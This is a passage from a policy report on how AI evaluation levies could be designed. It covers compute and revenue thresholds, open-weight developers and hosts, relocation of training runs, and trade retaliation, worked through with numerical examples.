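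California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered some of these companies. According to CSIS, its separate threshold for fine-tuned models was 10^25 operations and $10 million. At the chip prices above, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million. The bank in the example used 2 × 10^24 operations, so it would still have been exempt.

If training efficiency keeps tripling every year, the rate Epoch AI estimates, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, which is below even the EU's threshold. A start-up could then match today's frontier models without meeting any of the computing tests. The EU's AI Office could still designate its model as a systemic risk. The FRONTIER Act includes a power to raise thresholds, but covering this start-up would require lowering them.

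Under Hassabis's benchmark scores, the start-up would be subject to the levy, because the scores measure what a model can do regardless of what it cost to train. That could burden a small team that found a much cheaper way to train a good model. Benchmarks also give developers a reason to make their models do badly on the tests used for the threshold, though they would lose sales if their models scored low on tests that customers care about.

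### Counting computing power and cost

A size threshold needs sound rules for measuring whether a developer has crossed it. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that a developer should count everything it used in the project, including abandoned training runs and any larger "teacher" model whose output it used to train the final one. Their example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported direct costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model, a figure that excluded the cost of R1, a more powerful model it used as a teacher.

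Suppose a developer uses 0.9 × 10^26 operations for its final model, 0.3 × 10^26 for a teacher model and 0.2 × 10^26 for abandoned runs, or 1.4 × 10^26 in total. New York counts the original run and later modifications of the same model, so this developer might fall below the state's 10^26 threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has recommended leaving out discarded work, an exclusion that Casper and colleagues call a loophole.

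They would leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse images from the training data or testing for national security risks. Otherwise a developer could save money by testing less. They would also leave out the cost of open models and datasets that a developer downloads for free, because the cost of making them may be unknown. But they would still count material that the developer itself had released in, say, the previous six months. Without this rule, it could publish a half-trained model and then start counting from zero. Companies that formally work together would count as one developer, so that they couldn't split a training run between them.

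Casper and colleagues also want either cost or computing power to be enough to trigger the rules. A developer can often swap one for the other, for instance by paying people to write training data instead of generating it with a model. New York's rules and the FRONTIER Act instead cover only developers that meet every test. This protects small companies from a rule meant for large ones, but it lets a developer escape by staying below any one threshold.

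Whether a developer passes a spending threshold can depend on which costs count. A developer that spends $700 million on computing and $400 million on staff over three years passes the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold only if the rules count salaries. Casper and colleagues leave labour out of their definition of development. Michigan's H.B. 4668 would count only computing costs, and would cover a developer that spent over $5 million on a model and over $100 million on all its models in a year. CSIS thinks the bill's drafters had DeepSeek in mind, since a developer with a cheap final model may have run hundreds of expensive experiments first.

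### How many developers would pay

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many models are over each threshold. In May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concludes that New York's test would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. These figures are very likely too low, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they use.

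A separate list from Epoch AI, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25 operations and 22 more that might be. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, though it labels that figure speculative. It estimates GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, while CSIS counts the same model as above 10^26. When Epoch AI checked its method of estimating computing power from benchmark scores, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator could not bill developers from such estimates, so it would need them to declare their own figures and let it audit them.

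The 33 models came from only 12 developers, including much smaller ones such as Mistral and Inflection. If the 12 split a $30 million budget equally, each would owe $2.5 million. New York's higher threshold and revenue test exempt companies like these, at least until they grow.

The number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations is likely to rise quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such notable models by the start of 2027, with a range of about 10 to 80 across its scenarios, and more than 200 by 2030. In its middle scenario, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold each year. At that rate, a model trained with a tenth as much computing power as the largest would, 18 months later, have about a hundredth as much as the new largest. If New York never changes its threshold, "frontier developer" will eventually include companies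 far behind the frontier, and only the revenue test will exempt the small ones from paying.

### Exempting small developers leaves few payers

Under a revenue formula, exempting small developers costs the others very little. Suppose ten more developers, each with $100 million in revenue, joined the six in the earlier example. They would add $1 billion to the $150 billion in total revenue, so charging them would lower the original six's payments by less than 1 percent. Each newcomer would owe about $20,000, and the regulator might spend much of that checking its accounts.

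If the levy were split equally, including the same ten developers would cut each large developer's bill from $5 million to about $1.9 million. Large developers would therefore have a strong reason to lobby for a low threshold, while each newcomer would pay nearly 2 percent of its revenue.

A levy with few payers is also less stable. If one of the two largest developers in the example left, the remaining five would have $100 billion in revenue between them, so the rate would rise from 0.02 to 0.03 percent and each of their bills would rise by half. With equal shares, the bills would rise by only a fifth, from $5 million to $6 million. The revenue formula protects the smallest developer but makes the budget depend heavily on the two largest.

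Adding small payers wouldn't stop bills from jumping when a large developer leaves, because small developers have so little revenue. If the ten developers with $100 million each were also paying, the departure of a $50 billion company would still raise everyone else's bills by about half. A reserve fund would help more, since the regulator could draw on it for a year or two while it adjusted its budget.

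Lawmakers could also average revenue over three years, so that one developer's bad year doesn't shift a large share of the bill onto the others. Averaging would also give fast-growing newcomers more time before they had to pay. A developer with revenue of $100 million, $300 million and then $1 billion would average $467 million and stay below a $500 million threshold for another year.

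## How do levies affect developers who publish their model weights?

An open-weight developer pays to train a model, but other companies can earn most of the money from running it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, published its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that let anyone copy and reuse it. A cloud company could run R1 on its own chips and sell access by the token without paying DeepSeek. The cost of renting chips therefore limited the price of using R1, as Taboga (2026) explains in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. If a host had added a large margin to recover DeepSeek's training costs, a cheaper host would have taken its customers.

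Open-weight developers earn money in several ways. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi publish models but make most of their money from businesses such as online shopping, games and phones. Nvidia offers its Nemotron 3 Ultra model free and sells the chips that AI models run on. Moonshot AI, a specialist Chinese developer, sells subscriptions and access to its own models. After releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026, it had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to serve more customers. Once a specialist publishes its weights, it competes with every other company that hosts its model.

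A levy on training compute, or a fee per model tested, falls on the open-weight developer, which can't pass it on to the companies that host its model. A levy on tokens falls on whichever company runs the model. A levy on revenue takes a share of the little the developer earns from its own service. But if the rules count affiliates' revenue, a developer such as Alibaba would also pay on its shopping sales.

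### An example with three firms

Suppose a government has to raise $30 million from an industry with three firms:

- A closed developer sells 4 quadrillion tokens a year at an average price of $2.50 per million, for revenue of $10 billion.
- An open-weight developer sells 0.4 quadrillion tokens at 50 cents per million, for revenue of $200 million. It belongs to a group with total revenue of $40 billion.
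- A cloud company hosts the open model and trains none of its own. It sells 5.6 quadrillion tokens at 50 cents per million, for revenue of $2.8 billion.

| Levy | Closed developer | Open-weight developer | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lump sum, split equally between developers | $15m | $15m | $0 |
| Developers' revenue from models | $29.4m | $0.6m | $0 |
| Developers' revenue, including affiliates | $6m | $24m | $0 |
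| Revenue from models, including hosts | $23.1m | $0.46m | $6.46m |
| Tokens, charged to whoever runs the model | $12m | $1.2m | $16.8m |

The lump sum takes 7.5 percent of the open-weight developer's model revenue but only 0.15 percent of the closed developer's. If the open-weight developer raised its price to recover the money, customers could buy the same model from the cloud company for 50 cents. The group's shareholders would therefore bear the levy.

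The developer might also stop publishing its weights, depending on what triggers the charge. If it owes $15 million for any frontier model it trains, withholding the weights doesn't reduce the charge, but it might still withhold them if it needed cash and expected to earn more from a closed model. If it owes the money only when it releases a model, it can avoid the charge by keeping the model for internal use.

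The token levy works out at 0.3 cents per million tokens, which is 0.6 percent of the open model's price and 0.12 percent of the closed model's. Hosts would probably pass on nearly all of it, because many of them sell access to the same models and have little margin to absorb it. The number of hosting companies on OpenRouter, the marketplace for model access, grew from 78 to 131 in the year to November 2026, according to its *State of AI 2026* (2026).

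Some hosts offer models for free, so they have no price to raise in response to a levy. The free version of Nemotron 3 Ultra processed 4.56 trillion tokens in a week, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. Its host would owe about $13,700 on those tokens under the token levy and nothing under a revenue levy.

### Can customers switch to open models?

If a levy doesn't apply to open models, competition from them can limit how much of it closed developers pass on to customers. Suppose a customer thinks the closed model in the example is worth $2 more per million tokens than the open one. If the open model costs 50 cents, this customer will pay up to $2.50 for the closed model, which is its price. A levy on the closed developer alone changes neither the open model's price nor the $2 difference in value, so the closed developer must absorb the levy or lose the customer.

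If hosts also pay the token levy and raise the open model's price by 0.3 cents, the closed developer can charge 0.3 cents more too. The open model's price doesn't affect what the closed developer can charge a customer who thinks the closed model is worth $20 more, because that customer wouldn't switch over a small price rise. How much of the levy closed developers pass on therefore depends partly on how many customers are close to switching.

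Open models are now good enough for many customers to consider. Epoch AI estimated in May that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put Kimi K3 two points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a general index of model ability, at 30 percent of Claude's list price. Both estimates predate the closed models released in November. The gap usually widens after a major closed release, then narrows again.

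The saving is smaller than list prices suggest because Kimi K3 uses more tokens to do the same work. Taboga reports that running all the tests in that index cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, $3,443 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Fable 5. Kimi K3 was also less than half as fast as either closed model. Closed models are still clearly better at some kinds of work, including professional tasks and finding information in very long documents.

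Customers use open-weight models heavily on services that make it easy to switch between models. On OpenRouter, open-weight models processed 78 percent of tokens in the week of 23 November, up from 31 percent a year earlier. On a similar service run by the web-hosting company Vercel, their share reached 56 percent in August, according to Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.

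Much of this usage goes to Chinese models. Six of them handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week ending 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). But OpenRouter covers only part of the market.

Closed models still take nearly three quarters of the money spent on OpenRouter. Together with the token shares, this implies that an average closed-model token costs roughly seven to ten times as much as an open-model one. The earlier *State of AI* study found a similar division, with closed models used for high-value tasks and open models for large volumes of cheaper work.

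Customers who still pay so much more for closed models are unlikely to leave over a 0.38 percent levy. Many also have practical reasons to stay. Taboga lists switching costs, trust in the supplier and the bundling of models with other products. In Mozilla's survey of professional developers, the share of projects that reached production was 12 percentage points lower for those built on open models than for those built on closed models. Mozilla attributes the gap to a lack of good tools for running open models, rather than to the models' abilities.

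Market prices also suggest that open models compete more closely with each other than with the leading closed models. Around Kimi K3's release, shares in Zhipu and MiniMax, two other Chinese developers of open-weight models, fell by 35 and 17 percent, while contracts that tracked the expected value of Anthropic and OpenAI fell by 2 and 5 percent. Taboga warns against treating these falls as effects of the release, because other news was moving technology shares at the same time. The contracts also traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, where prices may be less reliable.

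A small levy on closed developers alone would probably cause little switching to open models. Developers would find it hardest to pass the levy on through the prices of their cheapest models, because customers already use open models for the same kind of work. A levy of several percent would give more customers a reason to test an open model, and those who found that it worked might not return to a closed one if the levy later fell.

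### Should open models be exempt?

Supporters of an exemption argue that an open model is a public good. Researchers can study it, and anyone can adapt it without paying, so the developer receives only a small part of the benefit. A fixed charge could lead a developer to keep its next model private, even if the public would have gained far more from its release than the charge raised.

The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, made a related argument against an early version of New York's RAISE Act. It warned that the bill would make large developers liable for harm other people caused with their open models, which would lead them to stop releasing such models. This is weak evidence about a levy, because a developer can budget for a $1 million assessment but can't know how much harm other people might cause.

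Many of the benefits also come from models that no evaluation levy would cover. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who use a phone to diagnose diseased cassava leaves without an internet connection. A model that fits on a phone is far smaller than a frontier model, so its developer would owe nothing even without an open-weight exemption.

An exemption would also need a definition of "open". Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. An exemption based on that requirement would cover none of the 16. One based on downloadable weights could cover Alibaba and Nvidia, which can easily afford to pay. Lawmakers could instead exempt developers with little total revenue, as New York already does, whether or not they publish their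 weights.

The argument for charging open and closed developers equally is that their models need the same tests. Checking whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon costs about as much for an open model as for a closed one. The open model may even cost more to test. Users can remove its safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes, so evaluators would need to try this themselves to see what the model could do without them.

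Testing before release also matters more for an open model, because the developer can't recall copies of the weights if someone discovers a dangerous ability, whereas OpenAI can restrict or withdraw a closed model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open model from Zhipu, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases and cost roughly $1,000 per release.

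A levy can treat developers equally without charging them the same amount. With a levy on revenue from models, the open-weight developer in the example would pay $0.6 million and still have its model tested. The closed developer would pay for most of the testing and could reasonably object that it was subsidising a competitor.

Charging the hosts would answer part of this objection, because the cloud company earns 14 times as much from the open model as its developer does. But the host didn't train the model and can't make the next one safer. It may also host dozens of models, and could drop the less popular ones if charged a fee for each. A levy of a small percentage of hosting revenue would avoid this problem if small hosts were exempt.

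### Current rules and proposals

New York has no exemption for open weights. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines "deploy" to include making a frontier model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", so publishing the weights counts as deployment. An open-weight developer owes the assessment if it meets the same computing and revenue thresholds as a closed one. Affiliates' revenue counts toward the threshold, so a conglomerate that gives its frontier model away can still owe the assessment. The law exempts academic research at New York's accredited colleges and universities and at Empire AI, a state research computing consortium, whether or not they publish their models.

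The EU AI Act exempts some open models from part of its requirements, though it doesn't impose an evaluation levy. Developers of free and open-source general-purpose models don't have to keep technical documentation for regulators or give information to companies that build on their models. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover developers that charge for their models or models that pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. If the EU added an evaluation levy with the same exemptions, open-weight frontier developers would have to pay it.

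Hassabis's proposal would cover frontier models "no matter their country of origin or whether they are open or closed". He told Axios that dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities could be in open-source models "beyond any government's control" within 18 months, though he also expects risks from closed models. Once the assessment he proposes became compulsory, an open model would have to pass it before anyone in the United States could download it. He doesn't explain how the standards body would stop a foreign developer from publishing its weights online without an assessment, or how it would collect that developer's contribution.

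### Charging a developer abroad

Suppose a Chinese developer with no office, staff or bank account in the United States publishes the weights of a frontier model. If it is large enough to owe New York's assessment but doesn't pay and files no disclosure statement, the daily fines come to $365,000 a year. The state would struggle to collect either the fines or the assessment. It couldn't seize payments from an American company that hosts the model, because that company owes the developer nothing.

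The state has more power over a developer that sells access to American customers or belongs to a group with American assets. Alibaba, for instance, has cloud operations and a stock listing in the United States, so a ban on doing business in New York could cost it far more than the assessment. Such a ban would have little effect on a developer that earns nothing in the country.

If a foreign developer doesn't pay, the others may have to cover its share. In the three-firm example, the closed developer's bill under the lump sum would rise from $15 million to $30 million, while the cloud company would still offer the competitor's model.

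An American cloud company that hosts a Chinese model is probably safe from New York's daily fine. The penalty clause could be read as covering hosts, because it applies to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure. But the fine is for failing to file a disclosure that the section requires, and the section requires one only from large frontier developers. Lawmakers who wanted to charge hosts would need to say so explicitly.

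A levy on local hosts could raise a useful amount. OpenRouter processed 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November. A levy of 0.3 cents per million tokens on the 78 percent that went to open-weight models would raise about $585,000 a week, or $30 million a year. The government could ask OpenRouter to collect the money instead of billing 131 hosts itself, but some of those hosts are probably abroad, and customers could avoid the levy by buying from them directly.

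A levy on companies that host open models could pay for testing Chinese models without their developers' help, because evaluators can download the weights. If a test found a serious danger, the government could warn users or order local hosts to stop offering the model. The levy would also reduce the price advantage that open models gain when only developers of closed models pay.

But evaluators could start only after the developer had published the weights, when other people would already have copies. The levy would give the developer no reason to submit its next model early or to add better safeguards. It would also miss companies that run open models on their own machines, because they don't pay a host. Mozilla found that the best model that can run on a single server scored only ten points below the leading model on the general index of ability.

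## Could a levy move training runs to other jurisdictions?

A developer could try to escape a levy by training its next model elsewhere, moving its headquarters, withholding its models from the jurisdiction that imposes the levy, or recording its sales in another country. When an activity subject to a levy moves to a jurisdiction without one, economists call it leakage. The table shows which levies a developer would escape with each response.

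| What triggers the levy | Train elsewhere | Move headquarters | Withhold the model | Record sales elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training in the jurisdiction | Escapes | Still owes | Still owes | Still owes |
| Headquarters there | Still owes | Escapes | Still owes | Still owes |
| Sales recorded by a local subsidiary | Still owes | Still owes | Escapes | Escapes |
| Sales to customers located there | Still owes | Still owes | Escapes | Still owes |
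| New York's assessment | Still owes | Still owes | Escapes only if the developer also builds and runs nothing there | Still owes |

A company that moved its training from Buffalo to Texas would still owe New York's assessment for serving New Yorkers. If it stopped serving them but kept researchers in Manhattan, it might still owe the assessment, because the N.Y. General Business Law covers work done in the state "in whole or in part". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices in New York City.

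The cheapest way for a developer to respond to a levy is to record its sales in another country. Many American technology companies already bill European customers through Irish subsidiaries, so a French levy on revenue recorded in France would raise little. Digital services taxes avoid this problem by counting revenue from local users, whichever subsidiary records it.

Moving the headquarters costs far more. If a developer paid 2,000 employees $200,000 each to relocate, it would spend $400 million, as much as forty years of a $10 million annual levy. The move would not reduce a levy based on where customers are.

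### What it would cost to move one training run

A training run of 10^27 operations on the same $2-an-hour chips as in the earlier examples would take 694 million chip-hours and cost about $1.39 billion. With 200,000 chips, it would last 145 days. A levy of 0.05 percent of the run's cost would be about $700,000, and a levy of 5 percent would be about $69 million.

To compare these with other costs, suppose that each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts. The run then uses 972 million kilowatt-hours. Suppose also that the developer makes a gross profit of $2.5 billion a month, roughly what Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and PitchBook's margin estimate imply, and that the new model will raise this by 4 percent. Each month of delay then costs the developer $100 million.

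| Difference between two places | Cost for this run | Share of the run's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Levy of 0.05 percent | $0.7 million | 0.05% |
| Levy of 5 percent | $69 million | 5% |
| Electricity 1 cent dearer per kilowatt-hour | $9.7 million | 0.7% |
| Electricity 14 cents dearer | $136 million | 9.8% |
| One month's delay | $100 million | 7.2% |
| Chip rents 10 percent higher | $139 million | 10% |
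| Half as many chips, so the run takes 145 days longer | $476 million | 34% |

Industrial electricity prices in Texas and California have recently differed by roughly 14 cents per kilowatt-hour. That difference would cost the developer twice as much as the 5 percent levy. A difference of 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour, or a delay of about five hours, would be enough to outweigh the 0.05 percent levy.

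A developer saves money by moving training to another jurisdiction when the levy exceeds the cost of moving. For example, if the move requires $5 million of engineering and legal work, the levy applies only to local training, and electricity and chips cost the same in both places, moving saves money once the levy exceeds $5 million.

| Developer's situation | Cost of moving | Levy rate at which moving pays |
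|---|---|---|
| Capacity ready elsewhere, no time lost | $5 million | 0.4% |
| Capacity ready elsewhere, one week lost | $28 million | 2% |
| Same, but it must sublet its existing capacity at a 10 percent loss | $167 million | 12% |
| New capacity ready six months later | $605 million | 44% |

If five developers split a $50 million evaluation levy equally and each carried out one such run a year, the levy would equal 0.7 percent of the run's cost. That is too little to justify losing a week to move the run elsewhere. But a company with spare data centres in several states could move the run without delay and save money. A levy on local training is therefore a poor way to fund evaluation, even at a low rate, because the biggest companies can avoid it most easily.

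Before construction of a data centre starts, the developer can choose another site without extra delay or stranded equipment. If two sites cost exactly the same, even a 0.05 percent levy could decide between them. But costs rarely match that closely, and the levy would affect the choice only if the developer expected it to last for much of the building's life.

### Evidence from data-centre tax breaks

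Most American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, which gives some evidence of how companies respond to charges of several percent. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's audit commission, JLARC, found that Virginia's exemption saved companies $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Without it, they would pay a sales tax of 6 to 7 percent, depending on the region. On $7 billion of equipment, that is at least $420 million, compared with $3.5 million for a levy of 0.05 percent. Companies replace much of this equipment every three to five years, and would pay the tax again each time.

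Company representatives told the commission that without the exemption they would build only what was "absolutely necessary" in Virginia and that other development would probably go elsewhere. They wanted the legislature to extend the exemption beyond 2035, so they had a reason to exaggerate. In JLARC's earlier study, *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives*, representatives ranked incentives among their top four factors in choosing a location. All of them said the exemption had been the deciding factor when two sites had similar costs.

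In 2022, researchers evaluating Georgia's data-centre exemption assumed that it was responsible for 90 percent of data-centre construction, a figure they took from Virginia's work. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025) puts the figure at 30 percent and estimates that the other 70 percent would have gone ahead anyway. It uses records of 34 data centres that had used or applied for the exemption, and a database of sites in all 50 states.

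State and local sales taxes in Georgia total roughly 7 percent. If the effect were proportional to the rate, a 5 percent levy on the same purchases would deter about 21 percent of construction, and a 0.05 percent levy about 0.2 percent. This extrapolation is crude because companies may ignore a very small charge. Justice and Shepherd also warn that uncertainty about future taxes can discourage long-term investment, which matters for a levy whose rate changes every year with an agency's budget.

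Training may be easier to move than most data-centre work. A data centre that answers customers' questions benefits from being near them, but one used for training doesn't need to be. The 2024 Virginia report suggests that this could allow rural areas far from customers to compete for training. Estimates for data centres in general could therefore understate how readily training would move.

States have recently begun to charge data centres more, which should produce better evidence. In June 2026, Virginia approved the first statewide American tax tied specifically to data centres' electricity use, according to Taylor's *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (2026). The tax is capped, according to Aton's *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* (2026), so it will be a weak test of how companies respond to a larger charge. Ohio's governor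 has imposed a moratorium on the state's exemption for data centres, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies*. If construction there shifts to neighbouring states, researchers will have a clearer case to study.

### Evidence from Europe's carbon price

Under the EU's emissions trading system, power stations and large factories must hold a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Politicians feared that companies would move production to countries without a carbon price. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) examines whether this happened, using data from 2007 to 2014 on 1,122 multinationals, 261 of which owned sites covered by the system. The multinationals already operated in several regions, so they could move production more easily than most companies.

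Europe's share of the covered companies' emissions did not fall relative to its share of the other companies' emissions, as it should have if the covered companies had shifted production abroad. The study ruled out a leakage rate above 14 percent, meaning that for every 100 tonnes a company cut in Europe, its emissions elsewhere rose by at most 14 tonnes. The result also held for manufacturers in industries that the European Commission considered most likely to move.

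The average permit price was only about €10 a tonne, and many factories got free permits, so these companies had little reason to leave. The study also couldn't detect production that moved to a competitor. The World Commerce Review's *The EU must stop carbon leakage at the border* argues that leakage could increase as carbon prices rise. The findings are therefore more reassuring about a 0.05 percent levy than about a 5 percent levy.

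Dechezleprêtre and colleagues do cite a German study in which carbon pricing increased investment abroad, mainly by a small group of firms with relatively little fixed capital. An AI developer that rents its computing power also has little fixed capital, but it may be unable to move quickly if, like Anthropic, it cannot cancel most of its computing contracts.

They also cite a survey of about 800 European manufacturers, in which firms covered by the system were more likely than others to say they would consider shrinking their European operations in response to future carbon prices. As in Virginia and Georgia, researchers later found less movement in the data than companies' statements had suggested. An AI developer's threat to leave because of a levy deserves similar caution.

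### Power, permits and chips

Recent choices of sites for AI data centres suggest that developers care most about getting power and chips quickly. In 2024, xAI put its Colossus supercomputer in a disused factory in Memphis and had it running in about four months, whereas JLARC says an ordinary data-centre building takes 12 to 18 months to construct. Nscale and Aker chose Narvik, in northern Norway, for a large AI data centre because it has cheap hydroelectric power and a cool climate.

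Taxes mattered more in Louisiana, where Meta is building one of its biggest data centres. The state adopted a sales-tax exemption for such projects in 2024, the year Meta announced the site. But Meta also needed a utility that would build new gas-fired power stations for it, so the exemption alone doesn't explain why it chose the state.

A developer leaving the United States would also need chips. In May 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI among its planned users. The campus needs American export licences for its most advanced chips. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If each performed 10^15 useful operations a second, the training run in the example would take about 331 days on these chips. Further licences could shorten this, but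 the American government would have to grant them.

New York's pause on large new data centres is a much stronger deterrent to local training than its levy. Governor Hochul imposed the one-year pause in July 2026, after the legislature had passed a similar moratorium, as Hughes (2026) reports in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*. The state said it was protecting the environment and the electricity grid, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values the halted projects at $10 billion.

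The moratorium and the levy will overlap for about six months in 2027. If construction in New York falls behind other states then, researchers could easily blame the levy for a gap that the moratorium caused.

### Models withheld from a market

A developer can withhold a model without moving any equipment. In the best-known cases, companies mostly cited legal risk. In June 2024, Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, saying that the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, might force it to open its products to rivals in ways that would weaken privacy and security. It brought most of the features to European iPhones the following spring. Also in 2024, Meta withheld its image-capable Llama models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. It had been in a dispute with European regulators over using people's posts as training data.

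Neither company objected to a fee, so these cases are better evidence about testing rules and liability than about levies, though companies may also cite legal uncertainty as a bargaining argument.

Canada's Online News Act of 2023 is a closer comparison, because it made large platforms negotiate payments to news publishers. Meta responded by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, arguing that publishers benefited from posting links and that news was worth little to its business. Google threatened to remove news links, complaining of "uncapped financial liability", but kept them after the government agreed to a fixed payment of C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation.

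Meta could remove news and keep most of its Canadian business. A frontier developer that withheld its main model would lose much more. If 4 percent of Anthropic's $80 billion revenue came from New York, leaving the state would cost it $3.2 billion in sales and, at a 44 percent margin, about $1.4 billion in gross profit. Giving that up to avoid a $1 million assessment would be irrational.

A smaller company might reasonably leave. Suppose five developers split a $5 million budget equally, and one of them has $600 million in worldwide revenue but only $1 million from New York. It would owe $1 million but make only $440,000 in gross profit from the state, so it would save money by leaving if it had no staff or computers there. If the five instead split the budget in proportion to their worldwide revenue, which totals $200 billion, it would owe $15,000 and would stay. Google's agreement suggests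 that a cap known in advance can also help keep a developer from leaving, even when the payment is large.

### Trade retaliation

If a country other than the United States charges an evaluation levy, the American government may retaliate, because most of the companies that would owe the levy are American.

Canada gave way to US trade pressure in 2025. Its digital services tax charged large companies 3 percent of their annual revenue from Canadian users, after the first C$20 million, and the first payments were to cover revenue back to 2022. Three days before those payments were due, President Trump broke off trade talks. Two days later, Canada announced that it would withdraw the tax, and the talks resumed. Canada had expected the tax to raise about C$7 billion over five years, but it sent roughly three quarters of its goods exports to the United States.

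On 26 June 2026, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that taxes American companies' digital services, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). He said the tariff would override existing trade deals and apply immediately. Google apparently expects the French tax to survive the threat, since it plans to raise its surcharge for that tax in January.

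Trump's legal options are narrower than the threat implied. In February, the Supreme Court struck down tariffs he had imposed under emergency powers. He replaced them with a 10 percent global tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act, which allows tariffs for only 150 days. Section 301 of the same act lets the government impose larger and longer-lasting tariffs, but only after an investigation.

The US government is using Section 301 now. In November, the Office of the US Trade Representative ruled against 14 economies (USTR, 2026). The resulting tariff proposals cover China, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, among others (Stan, 2026, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU*). These cases concern excess manufacturing capacity, but between 2019 and 2021 the office also completed investigations of digital taxes in France, Britain and several other countries.

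Retaliation could easily cost a country more than an evaluation levy would raise. After its investigation of the French tax, the United States planned a 25 percent tariff on $1.3 billion of French goods but suspended it before collecting anything. If trade had stayed the same, the tariff would have cost $325 million a year, more than six times as much as a $50 million levy would raise, though American buyers would have borne part of that cost.

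It is unclear whether an evaluation levy would provoke the same response. The South China Morning Post's *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that impose digital services tax* (2026) describes the June threat as part of a push against foreign efforts to tax or regulate American technology companies, and a levy could count as one. In December 2025, the Trade Representative's office named the French AI developer Mistral among European companies that might face restrictions in response to EU rules. On the other hand, the European Commission already charges American platforms for supervision, and the June threat was about digital services taxes. A country could reduce the risk by charging its own developers under the same formula and publishing accounts to show that the levy covers only the cost of oversight.

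The federal administration doesn't impose tariffs on New York, but it can challenge the state's law in court or persuade Congress to override it. Spangler notes that a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

### Charging where people use the model

The simplest way to keep a levy from moving training runs to other jurisdictions is to charge developers where people use their models. A developer would then owe the same levy whether it trained in Texas, Norway or Abu Dhabi, because its customers would stay where they are. Irwin and colleagues based their proposed token tax on this principle.

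The law would need a rule for locating customers. A bank might have its headquarters in London, employees in New York and software that sends requests from a server in Ireland. A regulator could use the billing address, which is easy to check but would assign all of the bank's usage to London. It could instead ask for usage by office, which would be more accurate, but collecting the data might cost more than the levy raised. For sales to individuals, it could copy the EU's value-added tax rules, which generally require sellers of digital services to keep two matching pieces of evidence of a customer's location, such as a billing address and an IP address.

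A levy based only on use would miss a developer that keeps a powerful model for its own research. New York avoids this gap for work done in the state because its assessment also covers development. A country could charge developers that either train a frontier model there or offer one to its residents, and base the charge on worldwide revenue. Moving a training run abroad would then not reduce the charge for a developer that still sold there.

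### Common minimum rates and shared tests

Governments could also agree on a minimum levy on training. If the minimum were 0.05 percent and a developer trained the $1.39 billion model in a country that charged nothing, the developer's home country would collect the $700,000. Moving the training run would save nothing unless the developer also moved its headquarters to a country outside the agreement.

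The global minimum tax on corporate profits works in a similar way. More than 130 countries backed its 15 percent rate in 2021, but in January 2026 negotiators agreed to exempt American-owned groups from its main top-up rules. A minimum AI levy with the same exemption would miss most frontier developers. Any minimum would also fit badly with levies that only recover an agency's costs, because a country whose regulator costs little to run might have to collect more than it needed. For a charge as small as 0.05 percent, the leakage would probably be too small to justify negotiating an agreement.

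Mutual recognition of tests would help more with small levies, because it cuts what developers pay for duplicate tests. Suppose ten jurisdictions each spend $20 million testing the same models. Developers that sell in all ten pay $200 million between them. If one jurisdiction does the testing and the other nine each spend $2 million checking its results, the total falls to $38 million. Developers would then have less reason to withhold a model from a small market, where the cost of a separate test could exceed the profit.

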